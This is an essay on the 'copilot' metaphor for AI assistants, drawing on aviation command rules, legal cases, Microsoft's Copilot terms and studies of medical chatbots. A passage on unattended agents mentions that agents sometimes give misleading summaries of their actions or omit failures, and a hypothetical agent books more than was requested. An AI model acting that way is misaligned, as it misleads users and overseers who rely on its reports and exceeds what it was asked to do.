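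Sellen and Horvitz recommend that AI systems show well-calibrated confidence levels, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. They also recommend that new users see examples of both correct and incorrect output, and that developers check usage data for signs of over-reliance. They cite research showing that a recommendation can affect people's judgement differently depending on whether they see it before or after making their own assessment.

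### Autopilot lessons under a copilot's name

Nearly all of these lessons come from autopilots, automatic throttles and plant controllers. The exception is the Tenerife collision of 1977. Sellen and Horvitz discuss it under automation bias because junior crew members were reluctant to challenge their captain, so the danger was that a copilot would trust the pilot too much.

The article's two versions make the switch easier to see. The 2023 preprint offered lessons about working with "automated tools", and the 2024 version offered nearly the same lessons about working with "technological partners" under human direction.

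The switch matters because a copilot is one of the safeguards against an autopilot's failures. On Flight 006, the autopilot masked the problem and the first officer spoke up about it, though too late. A user who takes the word "copilot" seriously will expect an AI assistant to behave like the first officer. That is nearly the opposite of what the four lessons teach, which is to treat the assistant like the autopilot and keep checking it.

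The best reply is that "copilot" describes what designers should aim to build, an assistant that speaks up and helps its user notice mistakes. Until they have built it, they should expect the problems that autopilots caused. This position is consistent, and is probably what Sellen and Horvitz mean. But it supports using the word as a goal for designers much better than as a label for customers, who may reasonably assume that a product called a copilot already works like one.

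The lessons also vary in how much they depend on aviation. Limited attention, the fading of unused skills and the habit of trusting a reliable machine are general facts about people, and designers could also have learned about them from chemical plants. The difficulty of taking over from a machine is only partly general, because anyone can lose track of what a machine is doing, but few office workers have to recover within seconds.

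Most of aviation's remedies depend on an airline to carry them out. According to *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026), pilots may use automatic landing systems only within stated limits, such as a maximum crosswind, and European rules require pilots to spend 48 hours in simulators every three years. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (2026) reports that the FAA has repeatedly told airlines that their pilots must keep up their manual flying. A company that gives its staff an AI assistant can follow the advice to keep people involved by changing how they work. To follow the rest, it would have to pay for regular practice without the assistant, which it probably bought to save time.

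### Sarkar's objection

In *When Copilot Becomes Autopilot*, Sarkar, Xu and colleagues (2024) accept much of this but are more pessimistic. Four of the five authors, including Advait Sarkar, work at Microsoft Research. They start with Sellen and Horvitz's picture of a person who keeps control of the critical decisions, and argue that as AI improves, this control could exist in name only.

Sarkar and colleagues worry more about using AI for work that has no single right answer than about false output. Most discussion of AI's risks at work is about false output, but they think engineers largely know how to fix it. A summary may contain no errors and still leave out the point that mattered most to its reader. People tend to "satisfice", or settle for something good enough instead of looking for the best, so they are likely to accept a draft with no obvious mistakes. As mistakes become rarer,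 people will hand over more work and think less about what they get back, even though they are still in charge.

This is Bainbridge's problem in a new setting, and it weakens the inference that a person who has the final say also makes the critical decisions. Someone who approves 40 drafts without changing any has had the final say on each, but may not have made the critical decisions in them.

A defender of the copilot metaphor could answer that accepting good-enough work is often sensible, and that Sellen and Horvitz already allow for light oversight when the stakes are low. This holds for a routine email but is less convincing for a summary, because the reader cannot know how much an omission matters without knowing what was omitted.

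The evidence for the objection is suggestive at best. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) found that people with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking when they used it, while people with more confidence in themselves reported more. The survey, which covered 319 knowledge workers according to a summary from NJIT (2025), relied on self-reports and cannot show whether the confidence or the difference in critical thinking came first. People may also trust AI most on easy tasks, which need little thought anyway. Microsoft Research describes the wider findings as mixed, with some studies suggesting that AI can improve critical thinking when people use it well.

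Sarkar and colleagues propose a remedy that is close to a copilot. In their prototype for choosing a shortlist from a spreadsheet, the AI suggests criteria, sorts the rows, and then adds "provocations", short notes that criticize its own criteria and offer alternatives. A pilot monitoring is meant to make this kind of challenge, but here the same system produces both the plan and the objection. Users may also learn to ignore the provocations. Bainbridge warned that too many flashing red lights confuse operators instead of helping them, and Sarkar and colleagues leave the question of when and where provocations should appear to further research.

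### A digital copilot in medicine

Ong and colleagues, a group of clinicians and aviation experts, apply the metaphor to hospitals. They want doctors to treat AI as a "digital copilot" that supports human input, rather than an autopilot that replaces it. The clinician is the "pilot-in-command" and is responsible for the overall judgement, though the developers and the hospital share responsibility for safety. The aim is for the software to do a lot while the clinician still exercises real judgement.

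Their reason for preferring "copilot" is weak. They point out that few medical AI systems work independently, and conclude that AI is more like a copilot than an autopilot. But autopilots do not work independently either, since they follow a path the crew has set. They also cite a large international survey in which patients preferred clinicians to lead when AI is involved in a diagnosis. This supports putting the clinician in command, but a clinician could just as well be in command of an autopilot.

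The practical proposals are better than the argument for the name. Ong and colleagues would have hospitals do five things:

- test clinicians regularly on cases without AI, so that a decline in skill shows up;
- teach trainees to reason for themselves before giving them AI tools;
- agree on what every clinician who uses AI must know about its limits and biases;
- run simulations in which the AI fails, and sometimes switch it off without warning;
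- make sure that clinicians understand what a system is doing well enough to know when to stop using it.

The last proposal follows a rule that pilots who no longer understand what the automation is doing should reduce it step by step, or disconnect it, until the situation is clear again. Under these proposals, hospitals would supply some of the training and checking that the word "copilot" implies are already in place. Sellen and Horvitz write mostly for software designers, whose designs cannot make a hospital set aside time for practice.

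Ong and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison breaks down for large language models, the kind of AI behind most chatbots. Aviation's automation had known ways of failing and standard alerts. A large language model can give a false answer with complete confidence, and the reasons it offers may not reflect how it reached the answer. Ong and colleagues leave open whether anyone can make such a model keep to clear limits and signal its uncertainty. Their proposals are therefore better suited to an AI that marks polyps than to one that discusses a diagnosis, although the second sounds much more like a copilot.

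They suggest that hospitals should perhaps keep AI from trainees until the trainees have basic competence, but they do not weigh the benefit to a doctor's future skill against the harm this could do to today's patients. In a Norwegian trial, only less experienced endoscopists found more polyps with AI, and Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving it to trainees and early-career doctors first. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because every doctor in the trial had already done at least 100 colonoscopies. Only regular testing without AI could establish whether that is enough for basic competence.

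## Pilot in command: who holds authority over an AI assistant

Ong and colleagues call a clinician who uses medical AI the "pilot-in-command", and Sellen and Horvitz want users of AI assistants to keep final control. In aviation, command is a legal status with definite conditions, so one can ask whether the user of an AI assistant meets them.

### What the rules mean by command

The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, defines the pilot in command as the person who has "final authority and responsibility for the operation and safety of the flight". This person must hold the right ratings for the aircraft and have been designated pilot in command before or during the flight. Another eCFR rule, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, lets the pilot break the general operating rules as far as an emergency requires. The pilot must then send the FAA a written report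 if it asks for one.

Under the international definition in ICAO's *Rules of the Air*, the operator (for an airliner, the airline) or the owner of a private aircraft chooses the commander. ICAO makes the commander responsible for following the rules of the air "whether manipulating the controls or not". Before the flight, the commander must become familiar with all available information relevant to it. For most flights this includes the weather forecast, the fuel needed and what to do if the flight cannot go as planned.

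As on Southwest 345, the person in command need not be the one doing most of the work. US airline rules give the commander full authority over the other crew members "whether or not he holds valid certificates" to do their jobs (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). A commander must be a qualified pilot but need not be able to do everything the crew does. The copilot metaphor therefore allows for people using AI assistants for work they could not do themselves.

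The pilot in command also shares authority over a flight with others. The airline has operational control, which the regulations define as authority over starting, conducting and ending a flight. A dispatcher on the ground shares responsibility for planning the flight, follows its progress and can cancel it. The pilot in command has the final say in the air, but several others have their own duties and can be at fault.

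Leaving aside whether the person is competent, command has six conditions:

1. **One person.** At any moment, a single individual is in command.
2. **Named in advance.** The US definition allows a designation during the flight, so the naming does not have to come before takeoff. But it has to come before the decisions for which the person will answer. Nobody becomes the commander after the crash.
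3. **Final authority.** The commander can overrule everyone else aboard.
4. **Information.** The commander knows enough about the flight to use that authority well.
5. **Means to intervene in time.** The commander can change what the aircraft does before it is too late.
6. **Accepted responsibility.** The commander has agreed to answer for the flight.

The first four come more or less directly from the rules. The fifth is an inference. ICAO requires the commander to take whatever action will best avert a collision, which is impossible without working controls and enough time to use them. The sixth is also an inference, because the law imposes responsibility even on a commander who may have given it little thought. But pilots know what the job involves when they take it, and they can refuse a flight.

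The table applies the conditions to the user in four situations.

| Condition | Lawyer filing an AI-drafted brief | Customer asking a company's chatbot | Employee with an assistant the employer configured | User away while an agent works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | Usually | No | No | Yes |
| Named in advance | Yes | No | Rarely | Yes, by contract |
| Final authority | Yes | No | Over own work | On paper |
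| Information | Yes, after checking | Little | Some | Not while away |
| Means to intervene in time | Yes | No | Over own work | Not while away |
| Accepted responsibility | Yes | No | In part | Yes, by contract |

### A lawyer's brief

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline, a New York lawyer did his research with ChatGPT, which produced court decisions that did not exist. A colleague signed the brief without checking them. In June 2023 the judge ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000. He wrote that there is nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool, but that existing rules make lawyers responsible for the accuracy of what they file.

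A signature on a court filing, much like the designation of a commander, establishes beforehand who is responsible. Under US federal court rules, lawyers who sign a filing certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its legal claims. They can change every word of the draft and look up every citation, and they usually have hours or days to do so. The lawyer who signed the *Mata* brief had this authority and time but did not use them, which shows that command gives a person the opportunity to catch an error but doesn't guarantee that they will.

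Courts are less strict than aviation authorities about having only one commander. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a lawyer in Alabama added citations invented by ChatGPT to motions that a colleague had drafted. The judge reprimanded both of them and a senior member of the team, and removed all three from the case. She thought fines had failed to deter other lawyers. A count by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin supports her view. By 2026 he had recorded more than a thousand decisions worldwide about material made up by AI, many involving people without a lawyer.

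### A customer and a chatbot

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, flew and applied. Air Canada refused because its actual policy excluded applications made after the trip.

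In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". Air Canada also pointed out that the chatbot's answer had included a link to the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

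Moffatt used the chatbot but could not configure it, correct it or see what it was based on. Moffatt had no more command than a passenger who asks a flight attendant when the plane will land, so a copilot metaphor that makes the user the pilot in command gives authority to the wrong party.

Air Canada was liable without anyone having been in command. The company had authority over the chatbot and knew its own policy, but there is no sign that any employee was following the conversation or could have corrected the answer before Moffatt relied on it. The company itself could not count as the pilot in command either. US flight regulations define "person" to include a corporation, but a pilot in command must hold pilot ratings, which a corporation cannot hold. This situation is common for companies that put a chatbot on their website. The copilot metaphor doesn't cover it, because an airliner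 never takes off without a commander.

The decision came from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts, but the argument that the software is to blame has not gained acceptance since. California's AB 316, in effect since January 1, 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. They may still argue that the AI did not cause the harm, or that someone else shares the fault. The law does not specify who should be in command of an AI system, but it prevents a company from shifting that responsibility to the software.

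### An assistant the employer configured

Suppose a company's administrators connect an AI assistant to a folder of staff policies, one of which is out of date. Someone in human resources asks the assistant to draft an answer about parental leave, and the draft is wrong, but they find it plausible and send it.

The employee had full authority over the email. An administrator had authority over the folder, and a third person was probably supposed to keep the policies current. Any of them could have prevented the mistake, but nobody had made any of them responsible for the assistant's answers. The employee may not even have known which documents the assistant used. If the assistant can act as well as draft, and administrators have set it to approve its own actions, the employee also loses the chance to stop a mistake.

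The contract with the supplier doesn't settle the matter inside the company. Under Microsoft's business terms, as they stood in July 2026, the "Customer" is responsible for the design, development and use of any AI agent it creates with Microsoft's AI services. The customer is the organization that signed the contract. It also bears the risk of any use in which a failure could kill or injure someone. (Microsoft has revised the section on responsible AI use since then, most recently on November 15, when it clarified the rules for AI output, according to Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026).)

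Microsoft accepts a share of the risk in one area, by defending business customers against claims that the output of certain products infringes someone's intellectual property. To qualify, the customer must not have disabled the safety systems or had reason to know that its use was likely to infringe. Customers may not get around the restrictions that Microsoft has placed in the "metaprompt", a set of standing instructions to the AI model, or other technical limits. An airline captain may break the flight rules in an emergency, but a business customer has no comparable right to override these limits.

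The law generally holds employers responsible to outsiders for what employees do in the course of their work, so a person who loses money because of the email would usually claim against the company. This protects the employee from most lawsuits, but the company can still discipline them for the error, even though it began in someone else's folder.

An airline divides authority in a similar way but manages it better. The airline has operational control and the captain has command, but captains know before departure which decisions are theirs. A company could provide much of the same clarity with a short list stating who maintains the documents, who may change the assistant's permissions, and who has to read an answer before it goes out. The EU's AI Act similarly requires organizations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.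 This covers systems for screening job applicants but normally wouldn't cover an assistant that drafts emails about parental leave.

### An agent that works while its user is away

The user of an AI agent can look more like a commander than the employee does, because one person chooses the task, starts the agent and can call it off. But if this person sets the agent to tidy a customer database at 6 p.m. and returns at 9 a.m. the next day, they have final authority for 15 hours without knowing what the agent is doing or being able to intervene.

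Pilots can command aircraft from the ground, so distance alone does not prevent a user from commanding an AI agent. ICAO defines a remotely piloted aircraft system as the aircraft, the remote pilot station and the other components in its approved design, including the data link through which the remote pilot manages the flight. An AI agent could have a similar link if it reported its progress to the user's phone and waited for an answer before doing anything consequential. As long as the user was awake to answer, they would be in command of those steps.

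Frequent requests for approval do not necessarily help. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who have to approve one step after another stop paying attention to what they approve. The record of what the agent did may be too long to read and may come from several AI models working together. An agent's own summary is not always a safe substitute, because agents sometimes describe their actions misleadingly or leave out failures.

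Mitchell and her co-authors conclude that oversight is left almost entirely to users, who mostly lack the means to do it. They want developers to build in pauses at important moments and displays that help returning users understand what has happened. They want employers to rotate the people who supervise agents and train them to recognize fatigue. They also argue that long use of AI wears down the skills that oversight requires, which would make the problem worse over time. Their position paper relies on other people's studies, many of them about older kinds of automation, and some of its evidence on coding agents comes from users' own accounts. Their argument that users lack information and time doesn't depend on the claim about skills, however, because even a skilled user cannot supervise an agent while asleep.

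In October 2026 Satya Nadella argued that companies should treat advanced AI models like any powerful insider who might make a mistake or be compromised. He said an authorized person should always be able to stop a model mid-task, as The Next Web reported in "Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks". This is part of the fifth condition, and it is a sensible minimum because being in command of an agent requires that someone can stop it.

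A stop button still gives a person much less authority than a pilot in command has. A person has to know something is wrong before they have a reason to press it. The "authorized person" may also be an administrator who knows nothing about the task, while the user who is responsible for the result has no such control. And a commander often needs to do something other than stop. If an agent has moved half of a company's records to a new system, the right decision may be to finish the job.

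### What Copilot users agree to

Consumers and businesses use Copilot under different contracts. The October 24, 2025 version of Microsoft's consumer terms opens by welcoming the reader to "your personal AI companion" (Microsoft, 2025). These terms cover the consumer apps and websites, but not Microsoft 365 Copilot unless a particular app or service states that they apply.

Microsoft defines "Actions" as automated tasks that Copilot carries out on the user's behalf and at the user's request, and it makes the user "solely responsible for those Actions and any results or consequences". It is unclear how far a request extends. If a user asks Copilot to book one hotel room and it books two, the second booking is arguably not an Action, because the user didn't request it. But Microsoft could argue that the user has to pay for both rooms, because "any results or consequences" is a broad phrase.

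Microsoft also tells users to check Copilot's information "before you make decisions or act". This is good advice for someone reading an answer, but it works less well for Actions, where Copilot acts and the user may have nothing to check until afterwards.

The rest of the contract gives the user responsibility without much authority. Microsoft doesn't promise that Copilot will work as intended. The company may remove any feature at any time, and may suspend a user's access without notice unless the law forbids it. Consumers agree to cover Microsoft's losses and legal costs from claims arising from their use of Copilot, whereas Microsoft promises to defend business customers against some claims over output.

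The same document contained a line that drew ridicule in the spring of 2026: "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only." ITPro's *That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today* reports that Microsoft responded in April, calling this "legacy language" from when Copilot was a search companion in Bing and saying it would change the wording in its next update. Windows Central's *Microsoft dismisses a trending Bing-era disclaimer* adds that OpenAI also has users accept that they rely on its output at their "sole risk". Putting the risk on users is normal in the industry, but calling the product entertainment is unusual.

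Microsoft's explanation is only partly convincing. Its older terms, collected in *Bing Conversational Experiences and Image Creator Terms*, show that the phrase goes back to the Bing chatbot. But one of those versions also covered Copilot in Word, PowerPoint and Outlook for Copilot Pro subscribers, and few people use those programs for entertainment. Microsoft also rewrote the line in October 2025, six months before calling it a leftover, in the same revision that added the rule on Actions. The old terms described the services as "for entertainment purposes" and warned against using them for any advice. Microsoft added the word "only" and narrowed the warning to "important advice".

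Microsoft then changed its general agreement for consumer services, effective September 30, 2026. Microsoft's (2026) summary of the changes lists a new name for the Copilot section and a clearer statement of which versions of Copilot the agreement covers, but it doesn't mention the entertainment line, which was in the separate Copilot terms. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to the agreement on its page *Microsoft Copilot Terms of Service*, reports that the agreement now refers to additional Copilot terms on Microsoft's site instead of Bing's. None of this establishes whether Microsoft has removed the line as it promised.

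According to the passages that ConductAtlas quotes, the September agreement forbids users from letting the AI services make decisions or take actions "without appropriate human oversight" if these could seriously affect someone's legal position, finances, job prospects or rights. A user with a claim against Microsoft can recover at most one month's fee, or $10 if the service is free. So the user has to provide the oversight and bears nearly all the loss if it fails.

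These terms only divide responsibility between Microsoft and the user. A third party harmed by an Action has not agreed to them and may still be able to sue Microsoft, and consumer law in some countries overrides terms that are too one-sided. A court might therefore disagree that the user is "solely responsible."

### Moral crumple zones

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, compares a person who has responsibility but little control to a car's crumple zone, the part that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. The human operator can absorb the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

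One of Elish's main examples is Air France flight 447. On June 1, 2009, it was crossing the Atlantic when ice blocked its airspeed sensors. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable readings. They stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people aboard died. The pilots made serious errors, but Elish argues that public accounts concentrated on those errors and paid less attention to the automation, which had left the crew with little practice at flying by hand and then required them to do it in very difficult conditions. A cockpit can produce crumple zones even when its commander meets every legal requirement. A company that calls its software a copilot may take on this problem along with the metaphor's reassuring associations.

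Some evidence suggests that people are inclined to blame the human. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 participants in total. Participants imagined a two-member team at a bank whose work had gone wrong, for example by discriminating against loan applicants, with no indication of which member was at fault. They rated one human member's responsibility on a 100-point scale. Ratings were 7 to 14 points higher when the other member was an AI system than when it was another person, even when participants imagined themselves as the human member. They seemed to reason that the AI had less freedom to act differently.

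The cases were imaginary, and the higher ratings were not necessarily mistaken, because a human who works with an AI system often has more freedom than the system to question the result. But the participants assigned the extra responsibility without knowing anything about how much control the human had, so a crumple zone could form even if nobody intended it.

Elish's idea does not fit everyone who takes the blame for an AI system's mistake. The lawyers in *Mata* were at fault because they had complete control over the brief and could have found the false citations with a few searches. The idea fits the human resources employee better and the user of an overnight agent best, especially if that user is "solely responsible" for actions they never saw.

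The usual reply is that somebody has to be responsible, and that people who know they will answer for a result have a reason to check it. If blame were spread among the user, the employer and the software company, each might leave the checking to the others. This argument is strong and has experimental support. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), found that people made fewer automation bias errors when experimenters held them accountable for overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

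But in an earlier simulator study of professional pilots, *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that telling pilots they would be accountable made no difference. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often, but they may have been more careful to begin with. A sentence in a contract that hardly anyone reads is a much weaker prompt than either experiment used, and it is unlikely to make users more careful if they don't know it is there.

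Holding users responsible can still help when they cannot watch the agent. Someone who expects to answer for an agent's work has a reason to take precautions before leaving it alone, such as giving it a copy of the database or setting a spending limit. In the same way, a captain is responsible for the decision to take off as well as for the flight itself. This seems to be the best defence of making users answer for agents. It justifies holding them responsible for risks they could have foreseen and limited, but not holding them "solely" responsible, because the company that built the agent knows more about how it fails and is the only one that can change its design.

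A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how much both sides of this argument leave out. On March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was crossing the road with a bicycle. The operator in the driver's seat had to watch the road and take over if necessary. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, she also had to monitor diagnostic messages on a dashboard display and tag events for later review. She had a steering wheel and a brake and knew she was responsible, but she was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also faulted Uber for supervising its operators poorly and for doing too little about the complacency that comes from watching a machine that usually works. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge the company.

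She was not a pure crumple zone, because she could have prevented the death by looking up. But Bainbridge had explained 35 years earlier why a person in her position would eventually stop looking, and making her responsible did not prevent this. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the operators in each test car from two to one.

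## Qualified pilots and unqualified users

Having final authority over a task does not make a person good at it. Aviation authorities assess competence separately from command, and they require almost as much competence of a copilot as of a captain. The copilot metaphor puts the user of an AI assistant in the captain's place, but most assistants have no similar requirement for their users.

### What an airline pilot has to prove

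US federal rules set these main requirements for pilots at large passenger airlines:

| Requirement | First officer | Captain |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Airline transport pilot (a restricted version is enough) | Airline transport pilot |
| Minimum age | 21 | 23 |
| Flight time | 1,500 hours, or as few as 750 for military pilots and 1,000 for some graduates | 1,500 hours, with 1,000 in airline or similar flying |
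| Type rating | Yes | Yes |
| Medical certificate | Usually second class | First class |
| Simulator | A check or training every 12 months | A check every 12 months, and a check or training every 6 |
| Recent experience | Three takeoffs and landings in the past 90 days | The same |

Many airlines replace the standard simulator schedule with their own FAA-approved training programme, but they still have to train and test their pilots regularly.

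Every applicant for a pilot's licence has to pass a knowledge test and a practical test, so the licence shows that someone else has judged the pilot able to fly.

A type rating is permission to fly one type of aircraft, such as the Boeing 737. A captain with 10,000 hours on an Airbus still needs one before commanding a 737. The automatic systems of the two aircraft behave differently, and a pilot who does not know how a system normally behaves cannot tell when it is going wrong.

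The medical certificate reduces the risk that a pilot will collapse in flight or be unable to read the instruments. Captains under 40 have to renew it every year, and older captains every six months.

In the simulator, pilots practise handling engine fires and instrument failures that most of them will never meet in service. This slows the loss of skill that Bainbridge described. It also gives pilots experience of working out what is happening when an instructor makes the equipment fail. The 90-day rule keeps them in practice at ordinary takeoffs and landings.

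All of this helps a pilot notice when the other pilot or the machine is wrong. To notice an error, a pilot has to know what should be happening and see that it isn't. The captain of Southwest 345 could recognize the wrong flap setting because she knew which setting the two pilots had agreed on and where to check it. Since 2019, US rules have also expressly required the pilot who is not flying to carry out monitoring duties.

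Qualified pilots still miss things. That captain noticed the flaps late, and the captain of China Airlines 006 did not notice his aircraft rolling at all. Flight hours are an especially rough measure of competence. Congress raised the minimum for first officers to 1,500 hours after a Colgan Air crash near Buffalo killed 50 people in 2009, although both pilots on that flight already had more than that. The captain had reacted to a correct stall warning by pulling back on the controls, which made the stall worse. European rules let a first officer start with about 200 hours, a commercial licence, a type rating and a course in working as a crew. American and European regulators disagree about how much experience a copilot needs, but both keep testing pilots throughout their careers.

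### Three kinds of competence

To use an AI assistant, a consumer usually has to meet a minimum age and accept the terms. In a note on Copilot for individual users, Microsoft (2026) states that effective use "requires users to understand its capabilities and limitations". This requirement resembles a type rating, a pilot's qualification to fly a particular type of aircraft, but nobody tests whether users meet it. Microsoft adds that there might be a learning curve and that users might wish to look at its help pages.

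Microsoft's advice to check Copilot's output before acting on it only works for people who can check it. Even so, nobody should need a licence for a simple request such as a birthday poem.

That ability depends on three kinds of competence. The first is knowledge of the subject, such as medicine or tax law. The second is skill in using the system, which means knowing what to tell it, what information it has and how it tends to fail. The third is the ability to tell a good answer from a bad one that reads just as well. A pilot's licence roughly covers the first, a type rating the second, and practice in monitoring and handling failures the third.

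A person can have one of these without the others. The lawyer who did the research for the *Mata* brief knew the law, but he told the court he had not realized that ChatGPT could invent cases. A shopkeeper who cannot program may still be able to tell when a program adds up the day's sales wrongly.

Knowing the subject helps people judge AI output. *Understanding the concerns and choices of public when using large language models* (2024) drew on interviews with 17 people who had used AI for health information and found that those with medical knowledge were more likely to notice false statements. Doctors can also benefit from AI in their own field. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians included the right diagnosis among their top three in 75% of simulated consultations with AI help and 65% without it.

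But expertise in the subject does not fully protect users from a model's errors. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians on 16 questions each. The invitation did not tell them that the model's answer or its citations would sometimes be wrong. The physicians became more accurate overall, and their knowledge usually protected them, but they sometimes relied on the model when they should not have.

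Checking also takes time, even for people who are good at it. For *A Qualitative Study of User Perception of M365 AI Copilot*, Bano, Zowghi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 27 people at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, during a six-month trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot. Verifying and correcting the output often offset the time users saved. A user who cannot judge the output skips this work, and may therefore think the assistant saves more time than it does.

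### A medical trial with the general public

Bean, Payne and colleagues tested how much of an AI model's medical knowledge reaches an ordinary person who asks it for help (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 2026).

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions, mixing relevant and irrelevant details. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. The doctors agreed on the best response to each scenario from five options: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that a patient in each scenario should consider.

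Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK took part. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use any source they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Participants chose a response to each scenario and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Each group produced 600 answers.

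The researchers also gave the full text of the scenarios directly to the models. The table compares the results with the models' responses to participants.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full text | Named a relevant condition in conversation with a participant | Chose the right level of care, given the full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
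| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did about as well at choosing the level of care and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. All groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

The models' knowledge was lost at two stages. In conversation, the models named a relevant condition much less often than when they had the full text. Participants then left many of the correct suggestions out of their answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so participants were barely better than chance at picking out the right suggestions.

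To find out what had gone wrong, the researchers read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the participant's first message contained only part of the necessary information. Seven of these participants added more symptoms later. One participant whose scenario described gallstones never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

The models made mistakes too. In one conversation with a person in the UK, a model recommended both a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency number. In another case, two participants described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in similar words. GPT-4o told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to get emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as an extreme case of inconsistency, but only the second participant mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, a classic warning sign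 of this kind of bleed. A doctor would have asked the first participant how the headache began.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the distance between having symptoms and being able to ask a useful question about them. Doctors close this gap by taking a history. In a 1975 study the paper cites, the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the final diagnosis in 66 of 80 new patients. A user who has to close the gap alone needs to know which symptoms matter, and this takes some competence in medicine as well as in using the system.

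A few participants managed the conversation well. One corrected a model that had misread the symptoms of a kidney stone, and then reached the right conclusion. Another held back some information to test the model's suggestions later, much as a pilot might cross-check an instrument. Others relied on weaker signs, such as the impression that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

The trial probably exaggerates how much the models could have helped users. When tested alone, the models received a description in which doctors had already included the important facts, which no patient provides. The scoring also counted an answer as correct if any condition in it was right, which favoured long lists, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. The models alone also chose the wrong level of care almost 44% of the time, so even a user who passed on every fact and followed the advice exactly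 would often have gone to the wrong place.

The participants were also reading about symptoms instead of feeling them. Someone with a real pain in their side knows where it is, although fear could make it harder to describe.

Medical exam questions would not have revealed the problem. When Bean and colleagues tested the models on questions about the same conditions, in several cases a model scored above 80% where the people using it scored below 20%. Patients simulated by GPT-4o also did better than the human participants, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and their results did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard. Developers therefore have to test an assistant with the kind of people who will use it.

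### Later models

The three models are now old. Bean and colleagues expected newer ones to score higher on medical tests but were unsure whether people would benefit.

Much of the later research tests models without people. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, gave 45 case descriptions to 22 ChatGPT models, ten times each. The best model chose correctly between emergency care, other professional care and self-care 74% of the time, and newer models were not better overall. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) found that five later models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, judged urgency correctly in 70.1% of cases when the cases were written like patient messages, up from 63.6% in an exam format. This suggests exams can underestimate a model as well as overestimate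 it. But no members of the public took part in either study, so the models never had to deal with a person who leaves out important details, such as where the pain is. Both studies also predate the models on sale at the end of 2026.

The closest thing to a repeat of the Bean study is a larger trial in China. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* is the registry entry for the completed trial, which had 6,360 participants. Each participant read one of 48 cases, made a first guess, and then answered again after using either a search engine or one of two DeepSeek models. Recording the first guess improves on the British design because it shows whether each person's answer got better. The entry lists no results yet. The eventual results may overstate the public's ability because the researchers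 accepted only people with a good record in online surveys and excluded those who answered "don't know".

### When the assistant knows more than its user

The participants in the Bean study were nominally in charge of assistants with more medical knowledge than they had. Airlines avoid such an imbalance. A first officer may have more flight hours than the captain, but the captain can still judge what the first officer is doing.

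An AI system can also overtake a highly qualified user. "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" (Understanding AI newsletter, November 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, on November 20, 2026. Alpöge had worked on it with the company's AI, Claude, and said he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (Zvi Mowshowitz, "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis", November 2026).

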